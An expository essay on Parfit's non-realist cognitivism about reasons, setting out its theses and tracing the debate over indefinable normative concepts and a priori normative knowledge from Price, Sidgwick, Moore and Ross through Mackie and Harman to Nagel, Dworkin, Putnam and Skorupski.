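# Non-realist cognitivism about normativity: irreducible normative concepts, a priori knowledge of normative truths and the costs of the position

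## What the position claims

Non-realist cognitivism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral and other normative claims mean, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know. Its defenders believe that there are truths about what people have reason to do, believe and feel, and that nobody can restate these truths in the terms of psychology, biology or any other science. They also believe that these truths do not depend on what exists. Derek Parfit (1942–2017), an Oxford philosopher, named the position and gave it its longest defence in the three volumes of *On What Matters* (2011 and 2017).

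Parfit wanted to accept irreducible truths about reasons without supposing that some special part of reality corresponds to them. This combination is unusual. Philosophers who accept such truths have usually thought that there must be a special part of reality corresponding to them, and those who find that incredible have usually rejected the truths as well.

### Reasons and rules

The position concerns only one of the two senses of "normative" that Parfit distinguished, the reason-implying sense. Akhlaghi (2022) illustrates both in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truthmaking, and Ontological Cheating*. The claim that "lovee" is a misspelling of "love" is normative in the rule-implying sense, because the spelling breaks a rule of English. The habits of English speakers explain why the claim is true, and anyone can check it by looking at how they spell. Claims about what is illegal or bad manners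 work the same way. The claim that Adam has good reason to take care of his health is normative in the reason-implying sense, where a reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing, believing or feeling something. Parfit thought that no natural fact, social or physical, fully explains why such a claim is true, and that observation could not establish it.

We can tell the two uses apart by checking whether a claim leaves open the question of what there is reason to do. Someone can grant that a rule exists and still ask whether there is any reason to follow it. A poet, for example, may know that "lovee" breaks the rule and have a good reason to write it anyway. But someone who grants that Adam has reason to look after his health has already granted that something counts in favour of his doing so.

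Reasons in this sense are also different from motives. A smoker may have a strong reason to stop that does not move her at all. Parfit was willing to analyse other normative notions, such as wrongness, in terms of reasons, but not to analyse reasons themselves, where "we hit bedrock", as Mark van Roojen (2017) puts it in his review of *On What Matters, Volume III*. From here on, "normative" has the reason-implying sense.

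### Parfit's tree of questions

Parfit sorted the rival positions in metaethics by a short series of questions, each of which separates one or more views from the rest. His favourite example, the claim that we have reason to want to avoid future agony, can illustrate the method.

Non-cognitivists think that someone who utters that sentence is doing something other than stating a belief, such as voicing an aversion or recommending a plan. Parfit (2006) illustrates their approach in *Normativity* with a story from the Oxford philosopher Richard Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and the guest agreed that people use it to express concern. Hare told him that since he was concerned about several things, he could not sincerely say that nothing matters. Parfit replies that "matters"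 has a use Hare did not understand, in which a person can care about many things and still wonder whether any of them is worth caring about. Cognitivists take this doubt at face value, as a doubt about whether certain beliefs are true.

Parfit first asked whether people who make normative claims intend to state truths. This question no longer separates cognitivists from non-cognitivists very well, because expressivists, the present-day heirs of Hare, are happy to call normative claims true. They think that "it is true that we have reason to avoid agony" adds nothing to "we have reason to avoid agony". It is safer to ask about the state of mind of someone who makes a normative claim. Cognitivists think it is a belief, which is mistaken if things are not as the person takes them to be, while non-cognitivists think it is more like a desire, which is unsatisfied if things do not turn out as the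 person wants.

According to the error theory, which Parfit also called nihilism, the claim about agony expresses a belief, but that belief is false, as is every other belief about reasons. Parfit found this much harder to believe than the claim about agony. He added that any good reasons to accept the error theory would be reasons for belief, so there would be normative truths after all. This argument shows only that nobody could have a reason to believe the error theory, not that the theory is false. It also does not apply to someone who accepts the error theory only about morality and still thinks there are reasons for belief.

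If the claim about agony is true, it could be an irreducibly normative truth or a natural one. Naturalists hold that it is a natural truth, but they disagree about what normative concepts mean. An analytical naturalist defines them in natural terms, for instance by saying that "we have reason to avoid agony" simply means that we would be motivated to avoid it if we thought about it clearly and knew the facts. A non-analytical naturalist concedes that no such definition captures the concept, but thinks that the concept still picks out a natural property, much as "hot" picks out the energy of molecules without meaning anything about molecules. Parfit rejected both views. In *Reasons and Motivation* (1997), he compared normative concepts with concepts of time and logic, which nobody should expect to explain in other terms. His later arguments against reduction have had a cool reception, as Howard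 and Laskowski note in *The World is Not Enough* (2019).

This question differs from the question of *which* facts give us reasons, though the two are easily confused. Many philosophers are subjectivists about reasons, who think that all our reasons for acting come from our present desires, or from the desires we would have after informed deliberation. In *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, Parfit (2017) points out that this can mean two things. It can mean that being a reason *is* a matter of serving such desires, which is a reduction. Or it can mean that when a fact shows how an act would serve such a desire, the fact thereby has the further, purely normative feature of counting in favour of the act. This further feature is irreducible, so a subjectivist of the second kind could be a non-realist cognitivist. Parfit thought this view badly mistaken, because it implies that what agony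 is like gives us no reason to want to avoid it. But on his own account that is a mistake about what we have reason to want, and people's places in the tree don't depend on such mistakes.

The last question is whether irreducibly normative truths have ontological implications, that is, whether something must exist for them to be true. Robust realists, whom Parfit called "Metaphysical Non-Naturalists", answer yes. Non-realist cognitivists answer no. They still hold that the claim about agony is true, and not just in the reduced way that it is true "in the story" that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. *On Parfit's Ontology* (Mintz-Woo 2018) stresses that Parfit meant truth in the strongest sense. Parfit usually compared normative truths with arithmetic. He thought mathematicians need not worry that all of arithmetic might be false because there are no numbers.

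### Which normative truths we can know only a priori

If normative truths are not natural truths, it is unclear how anyone could discover them. Explaining Parfit's answer requires some standard terms.

A truth is *a priori* if a person can know it, or be justified in believing it, without relying on experience as evidence, and *a posteriori* if experience has to supply the evidence. Even when a truth is a priori, a person may need experience to acquire the concepts involved. Perhaps a person must have felt pain to fully understand the word "agony", but once they understand it, their memory of being burnt is not evidence for an a priori truth about agony in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature.

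A truth is *analytic* if it is true merely because of what the words or concepts mean, like the truth that vixens are female foxes, and otherwise *synthetic*. A truth is *necessary* if it could not have been false, and otherwise *contingent*. These two distinctions differ from each other and from the distinction between a priori and empirical truths. The usual example is the truth that water is H₂O. Most philosophers now think that this could not have been otherwise, but chemists had to discover it, and nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of the word "water".

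Parfit took the basic truths about reasons to be necessary, synthetic and a priori. They are synthetic because a person can deny them without misusing words. A subjectivist who thinks that the nature of agony gives us no reason to want to avoid it understands the claim and disagrees with it. But if neither the meanings of words nor experience settles whether such claims are true, it is difficult to explain how we know them.

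The claim to a priori knowledge does not cover everything that people say about reasons, and it would be absurd if it did. Consider a piece of ordinary advice:

1. This medicine will relieve your pain.
2. If taking something would relieve a person's pain, that is a reason for that person to take it.
3. So you have a reason to take this medicine.

The first line is contingent and a posteriori. It takes a clinical trial, or at least some experience with the medicine, to find out whether it is true. The third line is normative, but its truth also depends on what the medicine does. If the tablets turn out to be chalk, you had no such reason to take them, however sensible it was to think that you did. That discovery would not make the second line false, and it is hard to imagine a trial that could test whether relief from pain counts in favour of anything. Philosophers call the second line a pure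 normative truth, because it concerns what would be a reason for what and implies nothing about which particular things exist or happen. The third line is mixed. The claim that normative truths can be known only a priori is supposed to apply just to the pure ones.

Discussions of Parfit do not always separate pure normative claims from mixed ones, which also depend on non-normative facts. Akhlaghi reports Parfit as holding that there could be no empirical evidence for or against the claim that Mary's hitting John was morally wrong. Taken literally, that cannot be right, since a recording that showed Mary in another town at the time would be strong evidence against the claim. But no recording could show that hurting someone counts against an act. The distinction also matters for Parfit's thesis about what must exist for normative claims to be true. Akhlaghi, following David Copp, notes that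 "lying is wrong because God says so" implies that something exists, and he therefore restricts the thesis to pure claims. Even the stock example, "we have reason to avoid future agony", is slightly mixed, because it implies that we exist. The pure version is conditional: if some future event would be agony for someone, that would be a reason for that person to want to avoid it.

### The theses, and where robust realists part company

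The position consists of seven theses. The list partly follows Akhlaghi's, and a note after each thesis gives the robust realist's view of it.

1. Claims about reasons state beliefs. (Shared.)
2. Some of these beliefs are true. (Shared.)
3. They are not true merely relative to a person, a culture or a point of view. (Shared.)
4. No one can define the basic normative concepts in non-normative terms. (Shared.)
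5. Normative truths are not identical with natural truths, and natural truths do not fully explain them. (Shared.)
6. We can know pure normative truths only a priori. (Commonly shared, though a robust realist need not hold it.)
7. No part of reality, natural or non-natural, makes pure normative truths true. (Rejected.)

Only the seventh thesis is distinctive of the position. Robust realists, among them David Enoch, William FitzPatrick and Russ Shafer-Landau, accept what Parfit called alethic realism, the thesis that every true claim is true because it correctly describes how things are in some part of reality. Given the fifth thesis, normative truths cannot describe a natural part of reality, so robust realists conclude that reality contains non-natural properties or relations. On their view, when agony gives someone a reason, a relation of counting in favour holds between the agony and the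 wish to avoid it, and this relation is as much a part of the world as the agony is.

Parfit and robust realists both use words like "property" and "fact", so these words don't distinguish their views. Parfit thought that "this act has the property of being wrong" is only a longer way of saying "this act is wrong" and carries no further commitment, whereas robust realists think the property is what makes the sentence true.

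Robust realists know that they have to explain what these properties are and how they are tied to the natural features of things, and that they have to persuade people to believe in something that plays no role in any science. Akhlaghi reports that Enoch grants that this is a serious worry and that his view loses some "plausibility points" because of it, though Enoch thinks the view can withstand the loss. Parfit hoped to escape the objections to non-natural properties altogether by giving up alethic realism for normative truths, as he did for logical and mathematical ones. Akhlaghi suspects that many philosophers privately regard this as cheating.

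### Who holds it, and under what names

Parfit called the view "Non-Metaphysical Cognitivism" and "Non-Metaphysical Non-Naturalism" in 2011, and by 2017 he had settled on "Non-Realist Cognitivism". In his *Responses* he attributes it to "Nagel, Scanlon, me and others", meaning the American philosophers Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, whose work on reasons had long been close to his. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held a similar view. The British philosopher John Skorupski developed his own version, "irrealist cognitivism", according to which truths about reasons are not facts.

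Other philosophers tend to call this family of views a form of realism, although Parfit called himself a non-realist. Veluwenkamp (2017), in *Parfit's and Scanlon's Non-Metaphysical Moral Realism as Alethic Pluralism*, calls it a kind of moral realism, and Mark Schroeder (2011), reviewing *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, calls it "normative realism". Critics often speak of "quietist" or "relaxed" realism, labels that Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh (2021) applies to Parfit, Skorupski and Scanlon together in his doctoral thesis, *Anything but Quiet*. The disagreement is mostly verbal. These philosophers are realists if that means believing in normative truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, and Parfit called himself a non-realist only because he rejected alethic realism.

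Parfit was also generous in counting allies. He decided that his view overlapped with that of Copp, who calls himself a naturalist, because Copp allows that normative facts are non-natural if "fact" just means "true proposition". Akhlaghi, however, lists Copp among the position's unsympathetic critics.

It is hard to say how many philosophers hold the view. The best evidence on what philosophers believe is a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to 1785 English-speaking philosophers, though not every question to everyone. The question about theories of morality was answered by 1024 people. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 32% accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism, 21% constructivism (roughly, the view that moral truths are the outcome of some procedure or standpoint),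 11% expressivism and 5% the error theory, while 18% gave some other answer. The figures total more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one option.

The survey had no option for non-realist cognitivism. Its adherents may be among the non-naturalists, alongside the robust realists, or among the 18%. Several of its claims are popular individually. 69% of respondents favoured cognitivism about moral judgement, 73% accepted a priori knowledge, and 62% accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction. The seventh thesis probably has less support. On truth in general, 51% favoured the correspondence theory, on which a claim is true because it matches how things are, and 25% favoured a deflationary theory, on which there is little more to say about truth than that "it is true that p" amounts to "p".

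## Indefinable concepts and self-evident truths, 1758–1977

Long before Parfit, British moral philosophers defended two of the seven theses: that nobody can define the basic normative concepts in other terms, and that we know the basic normative truths a priori. Bedke's encyclopedia entry *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2026) traces this tradition back to Samuel Clarke, who replied to Thomas Hobbes in 1706 that some duties, including the duty to keep contracts, hold before anyone has made a contract. These philosophers, now called intuitionists, mostly wrote about "right", "ought" and "good". As Tanyi notes in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons* (2026), "reason" seems to have since replaced these as the fundamental notion, but most of the older arguments apply to it just as well.

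### Price on simple ideas

Richard Price's *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758) replies to Francis Hutcheson, who believed that people have a moral sense. Hutcheson thought that kind actions please us and cruel ones displease us because God made us that way. Price, a Welsh minister, pointed out that God could then have made us enjoy cruelty and dislike kindness. On Hutcheson's view, "wrong" would describe how cruelty affects us rather than cruelty itself, just as "painful" describes how a fire affects us.

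Price argued by elimination that the idea of rightness comes from the understanding, the power by which we grasp truths. When we try to define "right", we only come up with synonyms, so the idea must be simple. We can't assemble it from other ideas, as we can assemble the idea of a square from those of equal sides and right angles. A simple idea has to come from some power of immediate perception. John Locke had recognised two sources of ideas, the senses and the mind's awareness of its own operations. Price added the understanding as a third. Our eyes show us two lines, but we need the understanding to grasp that they are equal. According to the encyclopedia article *Price, Richard (1723–1791)*, he traced many other ideas to the understanding, including substance, duration, cause and possibility, so the idea of rightness could come from there too. To show that it does, Price asked readers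 to notice what happens when they think that gratitude is right. He was confident that they would find themselves grasping a truth about gratitude, not merely having a sensation.

This appeal to introspection is weak. Price thought that colours are not in bodies, although nearly everyone takes them to be, so he knew that people mistake their own sensations for features of things. He also argued that if "right" stood for a sensation, calling an action right would be as absurd as calling a sound square. But a follower of Hutcheson can say without absurdity that actions are right in the way that honey is sweet, because of how they affect us.

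Price had a better argument about definitions. If "right" meant "commanded by God", someone who said that it is right to obey God's commands would only be saying that obeying a command is obeying a command. If "right" meant "productive of happiness", the claim that it is right to produce happiness would be just as empty. Yet people who make these claims mean to say more than that, and people who deny them understand the words.

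Price was still a realist. He thought that rightness belongs to the nature of certain actions as unchangeably as having angles that sum to 180 degrees belongs to the nature of a triangle.

### Sidgwick's "ought" and his tests for an axiom

Henry Sidgwick kept Price's claim about the concept without most of the theory of mental faculties. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that "ought" and "right" share a notion that is "too elementary to admit of any formal definition". He reached this view by rejecting the alternatives. He argued that "right" can't just mean "suited to some end", because we also judge that certain ends are right. Nor can "truth ought to be spoken" just report that the speaker approves of truth-telling. If it did, someone who disapproved could truly say "truth ought not to be spoken", and both speakers would be right despite contradicting each other.

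Sidgwick did not think the notion had always been in the human mind. It might well have developed out of simpler feelings. But it doesn't follow that it is made up of them, and he complained that people who think so treat psychology as if it were chemistry.

Sidgwick was also more careful than his predecessors about self-evidence. He set four conditions that a proposition must meet if we are to be as certain of it as we can be of anything:

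1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. It still seems self-evident after careful reflection, which can expose it as a mere impulse or a familiar opinion.
3. It is consistent with everything else that we accept as self-evident.
4. Nobody who is as likely to be right as we are denies it.

Sidgwick thought that most rules of everyday morality fail this test, because people generally agree on them only while they stay vague. A few abstract principles do better, including the principle that a mere difference in time is no reason to care more about one part of one's life than another. He found this as self-evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals.

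The principle is reasonably clear, though Sidgwick had to refine it. He rejected the more familiar maxim that one ought to aim at one's own good, because "good" might just mean "what one ought to aim at", which would make the maxim empty. He also allowed that we may care less about a future good if we are less likely to get it. The principle also holds up on reflection, since most of us want to put off pain and have pleasure now, so if anything our impulses push us away from it. It also seems consistent with his principle of benevolence, that one ought not to prefer one's own lesser good to the greater good of another. The two conflict only if we add that each person ought above all to pursue their own good, a view Sidgwick never managed to dismiss.

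The condition about disagreement is harder to meet. Subjectivists about reasons deny the principle, since on their view a person who doesn't now care about next year's agony may have no reason to avoid it. Many subjectivists are able philosophers who have thought about such cases for years. Sidgwick said that when I disagree with someone and have no more reason to suspect error in their mind than in my own, I must be neutral for the time being. By that rule, someone who finds the principle self-evident also needs some reason to think that the subjectivists have gone wrong.

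### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore, a student of Sidgwick's, turned Price's point about empty definitions into the best-known argument in metaethics. It appears in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore took as his example the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". His argument can be set out like this:

1. If "good" and "what we desire to desire" expressed the same concept, then to ask whether something we desire to desire is good would be to ask whether something we desire to desire is something we desire to desire.
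2. Nobody who understands the words can be in any doubt about whether something we desire to desire is something we desire to desire.
3. People who understand the words can be in doubt about whether something we desire to desire is good.
4. So "good" and "what we desire to desire" express different concepts.
5. The same is true of any other definition that anyone might offer.
6. So goodness is indefinable, and it is not a natural property.

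Moore also considered whether "good" might have no meaning at all, but he thought it obvious that it has one, since everyone understands the question "Is this good?". In the same book he defined "ought" in terms of "good", so that "one ought to do this" means "this will produce the most good possible". Bertrand Russell pointed out that the open question argument counts against that definition too, and Moore gave it up, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts.

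Moore's argument generalises from particular definitions to all definitions, and nobody can test every possible one. His defenders reply that it seems to work against every definition anyone has found plausible, and each time for the same reason, the gap between what is so and what is good. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument inductive, so a new definition could be a counterexample.

The first four steps face their own problem, the paradox of analysis. A correct analysis of a concept has the same content as the concept, so it seems it should be obvious and tell us nothing. But some correct analyses are informative. Suppose a child can pick out circles but has never thought about what makes something a circle. If someone tells her that a circle consists of all the points on a flat surface at a certain distance from a centre, she may wonder whether this is right, although it is. So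 a correct definition can leave a question open even for a person who has the concept, and this might also be true of definitions of "good".

One reply is that once the child has thought it through, she will see that the definition only spells out what she had in mind all along, whereas this doesn't happen with "good" and "pleasant". Someone can become convinced that only pleasure is good and still regard this as a substantial discovery that others might dispute. The reply seems to me to succeed against the definitions philosophers have proposed, but it relies on our having reflected enough, and it can't rule out a definition nobody has thought of.

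Expressivists, who reject Moore's conclusion, also accept that these questions stay open, but they explain this differently. On their view, to call something good is partly to favour it, and no description of a thing can settle whether to favour it. So even if no natural definition of "good" works, that may be because "good" does something other than describe.

The last step faces a different objection, which became influential in the 1970s. The concepts of water and H₂O are different, which is why chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, but both refer to the same substance. Moore did not clearly distinguish the concept of goodness from the property, so he inferred a difference between properties from a difference between concepts. The water example shows that this inference is invalid. Goodness might be the same property as, say, pleasantness, even if we could not discover this by thinking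 about the two concepts.

Non-naturalists reply that goodness is not like water. The concept of water leaves a gap for science to fill, since water is whatever stuff explains the behaviour of what we find in lakes and rivers. Parfit argued that normative concepts leave no such gap. In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet where people use "good" to guide their choices, as we do, but where a different natural property regulates their use of the word. If "good" worked like "water", these people would be talking about something else and could not disagree with us about what is good. Yet it seems that they could. This counts against one theory of how "good" might pick out a natural property, but not against every such theory.

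Moore's argument therefore supports, at most, the claim that normative concepts are irreducible, which a non-analytical naturalist can accept. Showing that normative *truths* are not natural truths requires a further argument, and Parfit later offered several.

Moore thought that goodness, like numbers, has "being" but does not "exist". He also denied that there is any reality beyond the senses for goodness to exist in. The Stanford entry on Moore suggests that this could be read as an early version of the view that Nagel, Scanlon and Parfit later defended, though it is unclear what Moore meant.

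### Ross and the comparison with mathematics

The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross made the fullest case for self-evidence. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) listed several "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours and not injuring others. A prima facie duty is a consideration that counts towards an act's being one's duty, though other considerations may outweigh it. Someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend in order to help the victims of an accident still has a prima facie duty to keep the promise. A prima facie duty is close to what Parfit meant by a reason.

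Ross thought that these principles are self-evident in the way that mathematical axioms are. On his account, a child first finds that two matches and two more make four matches, and that the same goes for balls on a wire. By thinking about such cases, the child comes to see that it is in the nature of two and two to make four. In the same way, we first see that it would be prima facie right to keep particular promises, and later, when we are mature enough, that this is true of promises in general. Experience enables us to understand the principle, but it is not our evidence for it. Ross added that we trust our reason in both mathematics and ethics, and would have no justification for trusting it in only one of them.

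Ross limited the comparison with mathematics. An isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever else is true of it, but an act that keeps a promise may still be wrong because of its other features. He therefore held that we can reach only a considered opinion, not certainty, about what someone ought to do in a particular case.

Ross also believed that the moral order is as much part of the fundamental nature of the universe as the structure of space or number. Parfit used the same comparison with mathematics to support the opposite conclusion.

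### What self-evidence means

For intuitionists, "self-evident" had a different meaning from "obvious", though people often equate the two. It is obvious that a dropped heavy object will fall, but we know this from experience. It may take a moment to see that a grandmother could give birth to her own grandchild, but we need no evidence for this beyond understanding the claim. Bedke gives what has become the standard definition, from the philosopher Robert Audi: a self-evident proposition is a truth that we are justified in believing if we adequately understand it, and that we know if we believe it on the basis of that understanding. Writers before Audi tended to say that whoever understands such a proposition will accept it. Stratton-Lake (2016), in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, regards Audi's change as progress, because understanding can justify a belief without compelling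 anyone to hold it.

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a later chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore also warned against confusing our reason for believing a self-evident proposition with the reason it is true. We believe the proposition because it seems true to us, but it may be false.

Critics have long complained that intuition in this sense is not a method for finding anything out. A. J. Ayer, a generation after Moore, objected that an appeal to intuition is worthless unless we have some way to decide between conflicting intuitions. Intuitionists themselves disagreed about what is self-evident. Ross thought it as self-evident as anything could be that a promise creates a moral claim, but Sidgwick had considered the principle that he ought to keep his promises and did not find it self-evident. Moore declared in his *Ethics* (1912) that it is self-evident that the right act is always the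 one that most promotes the good, which Ross denied. Ross could only suggest that readers who did not share his view of promises think about the question again.

Defenders reply that people can fail to see a self-evident truth if they are confused, biased or haven't thought about it enough. That explains how disagreement is possible, but not who is mistaken. Ross, an intuitionist, had a method for deciding this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he treated the convictions of thoughtful people as data, compared them with one another, and gave up those that conflicted with convictions that held up better on reflection. But comparing convictions improves them only if enough of them were roughly right to begin with, and Ross did not explain why we should expect that.

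Bedke presses a further difficulty. It is easy to see how understanding the claim about grandmothers could be enough for knowing it, because that claim looks analytic, but the claim that promises bind us does not. We can't know most synthetic truths just by understanding them, so intuitionists need to explain what is special about truths like this one. Philosophers have worked on such explanations mainly in the last few decades.

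### Ayer, Mackie and Harman

Ayer's main attack on intuitionism, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), relied on the principle that a sentence states something true or false only if it is analytic or some possible observation would bear on its truth. The intuitionists themselves held that basic moral principles meet neither condition. Ayer agreed with Moore that moral concepts cannot be defined in natural terms, and concluded that moral sentences state nothing. On his account, as Pomona College's *Cognitivist Error Theory* (2019) summarises it, someone who says that it is wrong to kill the innocent is in effect saying "boo!" to killing them. Sidgwick's argument about contradictory reports does not apply to this view, because a person who boos is not reporting anything.

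Ayer's principle seems to fail its own test, since it is not analytic, at least on the ordinary meaning of "meaningful", and no observation bears on it. Ayer came to treat it as a proposed definition, but an intuitionist can reject the proposal. The idea that moral sentences express attitudes survived, since it doesn't depend on the principle.

Two books published in 1977, J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* and Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality*, attacked objective morality without claiming that moral language is meaningless. A reviewer who discussed them together in the New York Review of Books noted that both Mackie and Harman criticized linguistic philosophy. Mackie thought that analyzing moral language could not settle whether values are objective. He could therefore accept much of what Price and Moore had said about meaning and still hold that ordinary moral claims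 are false.

Mackie's best-known argument for this is the argument from queerness. Its metaphysical half is that objective values would be entities "of a very strange sort, utterly different from anything else in the universe". Knowing about them would have to both show people what to do and move them to do it. Objective values would also need some connection with natural facts. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) explains this puzzle with an act that is wrong because it causes terrible pain. The connection is neither a coincidence nor true by definition, so it is unclear what kind of "because" this is. The epistemological half is that we would need a faculty for detecting such values that is unlike any of our ordinary ways of knowing things.

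David Brink replied in the 1980s that objective values need not motivate everyone who recognises them. Parfit's distinction between reasons and motives leads to the same reply. This removes one kind of strangeness, but it does not solve the puzzle about "because" or change the fact that science has no use for a relation of counting in favour.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, Mackie's argument depends mainly on its metaphysical half. That seems right if the only reason to posit a strange faculty is that there are strange things for it to detect. But a non-realist cognitivist, who denies that there are any such things, still has to answer Mackie's question about knowledge by explaining how we know synthetic truths without evidence from experience.

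Harman argued, without relying on strangeness, that observation does not support moral principles as it supports scientific ones. When a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton," the best explanation of what the physicist sees includes the proton. The observation is therefore evidence for the physicist's theory. If you turn a corner and see some youths pour petrol over a cat and set it on fire, you see at once that this is wrong. But to explain your reaction, we need only mention what the youths did and the moral outlook you brought with you. Adding that the act really was wrong explains nothing more, because you would have reacted in the same way whether or not it was.

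Rationalists can grant nearly all of this, because they never thought observation was the evidence for pure normative truths. They reject the further assumption that we should believe only in what helps to explain our observations, and they point out that other respectable beliefs would also fail this test.

Mathematics is the usual example. Mackie expected this reply and traced it to Price, whose list of ideas from the understanding looks just as suspicious to a strict empiricist as the idea of rightness does. Mackie answered that an empiricist can hope to account for number, cause and the other ideas on the list, and should reject any that resist such an account. Harman answered that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, while nobody needs moral principles for that. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle the matter, because people had good reason to believe that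 seven and five make twelve long before there was any physics, and mathematicians prove many theorems that no science uses.

Reasons for belief make a better comparison. The physicist takes the vapour trail as a reason to believe that a proton passed. The fact that the trail is a reason to believe this does not help to explain the trail, or why the physicist saw it. If we should reject every normative claim that does not help to explain anything, we should reject this one too, along with the claim that we ought to believe only in what explains our observations. Mackie's argument also applies to reasons for belief, since if it is strange that a fact should call for an action, it is no less strange that a fact should call for a belief.

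A naturalist can resist by reducing reasons for belief to something natural, such as the tendency of certain kinds of evidence to lead to true beliefs. The reduction works only if it leaves nothing out, so Moore's question arises again, this time about belief. Even if the comparison succeeds, it shows only that moral knowledge is in no worse a position than some other knowledge we take ourselves to have, without explaining how we have any of it. The comparison with mathematics was not entirely secure either, since the philosopher Paul Benacerraf had already asked in 1973 how we could know anything about numbers if they have no effect on us.

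## Separating truth from existence: from Carnap to Skorupski, 1950–2010

Benacerraf's puzzle arises only if arithmetic describes objects, as it seems to. "There are prime numbers greater than a hundred" has the same form as "there are cities larger than Oxford", which could not be true if cities did not exist. In 1948 the American logician W. V. Quine turned this thought into a general test: a theory commits us to the existence of whatever must be among the things it is about for it to be true. If the test also applies to claims about reasons, Mackie seems entitled to ask what sort of thing the relation of counting in favour is, and how it fits into the world. From 1950 onwards, several philosophers argued that the test is mistaken, or that questions like Mackie's make no sense.

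### Carnap, Nagel, Dworkin and Putnam

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of logical positivists, distinguished two kinds of question in "Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology" (1950). An internal question arises within a linguistic framework, a way of talking with its own rules for settling what is true. Whether there is a prime number between 16 and 22 is an internal question, and anyone who knows arithmetic can answer it (17 and 19 are both prime). An external question, such as whether numbers really exist, concerns the framework as a whole. Carnap thought that external questions have no true or false answers, and that we can only ask whether it would be useful to adopt the framework.

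Carnap did not apply this to ethics, because he thought value judgements were disguised commands, and it is hard to see how he could have applied it to reasons. On his account, the rules we adopt settle the internal questions. The basic truths about reasons would then be true because of how we have chosen to talk, and people who chose differently would have different truths. A non-realist cognitivist can't accept that, because they think these truths are synthetic and hold for everyone. The external question is also awkward here. To ask whether a way of talking is useful enough to give us good reason to adopt it is already to ask about reasons, so nobody can ask it from outside the framework of reasons.

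Thomas Nagel replied to Mackie in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Mackie had supposed that if pain is objectively bad, pains must have a strange extra property. Nagel answered that to call pain objectively bad is just to say that anyone who can view things objectively has reason to want it to stop. This claim doesn't require any further entity, and we defend it by arguing about what people have reason to want. Mackie could reply that Nagel's restatement still implies what he found strange, which was that a fact should call for a response from people whatever they happen to want. Nagel does show that people who believe in objective reasons need not think of them as invisible objects. But robust realists don't think of them that way either. They think counting in favour is a relation, and Nagel says little to show that this relation isn't part of reality.

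Ronald Dworkin tried to rule out Mackie's question. In a 1996 article, "Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It", he attacked the external sceptic, who claims to reject the objectivity of morality without taking sides on any moral question. Warren and Thomasson, in *Prospects for a Quietist Moral Realism*, illustrate his reasoning with the claim that abortion is objectively wrong. This means that abortion would be wrong even if nobody thought so, which is a further moral claim. Anyone who denies it is also making a moral claim, that abortion would not be wrong in those circumstances, and must give a moral defence of it. Dworkin concluded that nobody can judge all moral beliefs from entirely non-moral premises.

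It is doubtful that denying a moral claim always amounts to making one. An atheist denies that God forbids us to eat pork, but does not believe that God permits it. An error theorist can likewise deny that abortion is wrong without believing that morality permits it, because on the error theory morality permits nothing. Dworkin could reply that we may do whatever isn't wrong, so the error theory has moral consequences. Even if he is right, it does not follow that only moral arguments can support the theory. Astronomy has consequences for astrology without relying on astrological premises. Warren and Thomasson also note that Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, argues in much the same way as Dworkin, so this way of arguing does not by itself favour the view that moral judgements are beliefs about irreducible truths.

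In *Ethics without Ontology* (2004), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that statements of logic, mathematics and ethics can be objectively true without describing any objects. He blamed the opposite view partly on the assumption that "exists" has one fixed meaning. Suppose a world contains three particles. It contains three objects if only particles count as objects, but seven if every combination of particles also counts. Putnam thought that neither answer is uniquely correct, since we can choose either way of counting and translate what we say into the other.

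People who count three objects and people who count seven have nothing left to disagree about once they understand each other, but Mackie and Nagel understood each other fairly well and still disagreed about whether agony gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. Putnam's comparison with mathematics is more promising, though mathematicians can settle most of their disputes by proof and moral philosophers have no comparable method.

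These arguments make it easier to believe that a claim can be true without describing an object, but they do not explain how anyone could find out that such a claim is true.

### The reason relation

John Skorupski tried to explain this in *The Domain of Reasons* (2010), a book of more than 500 pages in which reasons are the basis of logic and science as well as of ethics. His basic notion is a relation with several terms, which we can write as

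R(π, t, d, x, ψ).

This says that the facts π are, at time t, a reason of strength d for the person x to ψ, where ψ may be an action, a belief or a feeling. For example, the fact that the roads are icy may be, this evening, a fairly strong reason for Ruth to take the train. Skorupski distinguishes specific reasons like this one from what there is reason to do overall, once we weigh all the specific reasons. He also distinguishes both from sufficient reason, which is reason enough to do something.

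He also thinks there are three kinds of reason, none of which reduces to the others. Epistemic reasons are reasons to believe, practical reasons are reasons to act, and evaluative reasons are reasons to feel something, such as gratitude or admiration. Epistemic reasons have an additional term, the set of facts that the person could come to know. Skorupski adds it because otherwise every fact might count as a reason for everyone to believe it, even facts that nobody could discover.

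Other normative notions depend on these three. Moral wrongness, for instance, depends on reasons to blame. In an earlier article, Skorupski (2007) defended the claim that the concept of a reason is the only normative ingredient in any normative concept. He rejected the stronger claim that we can define every normative word in terms of reasons.

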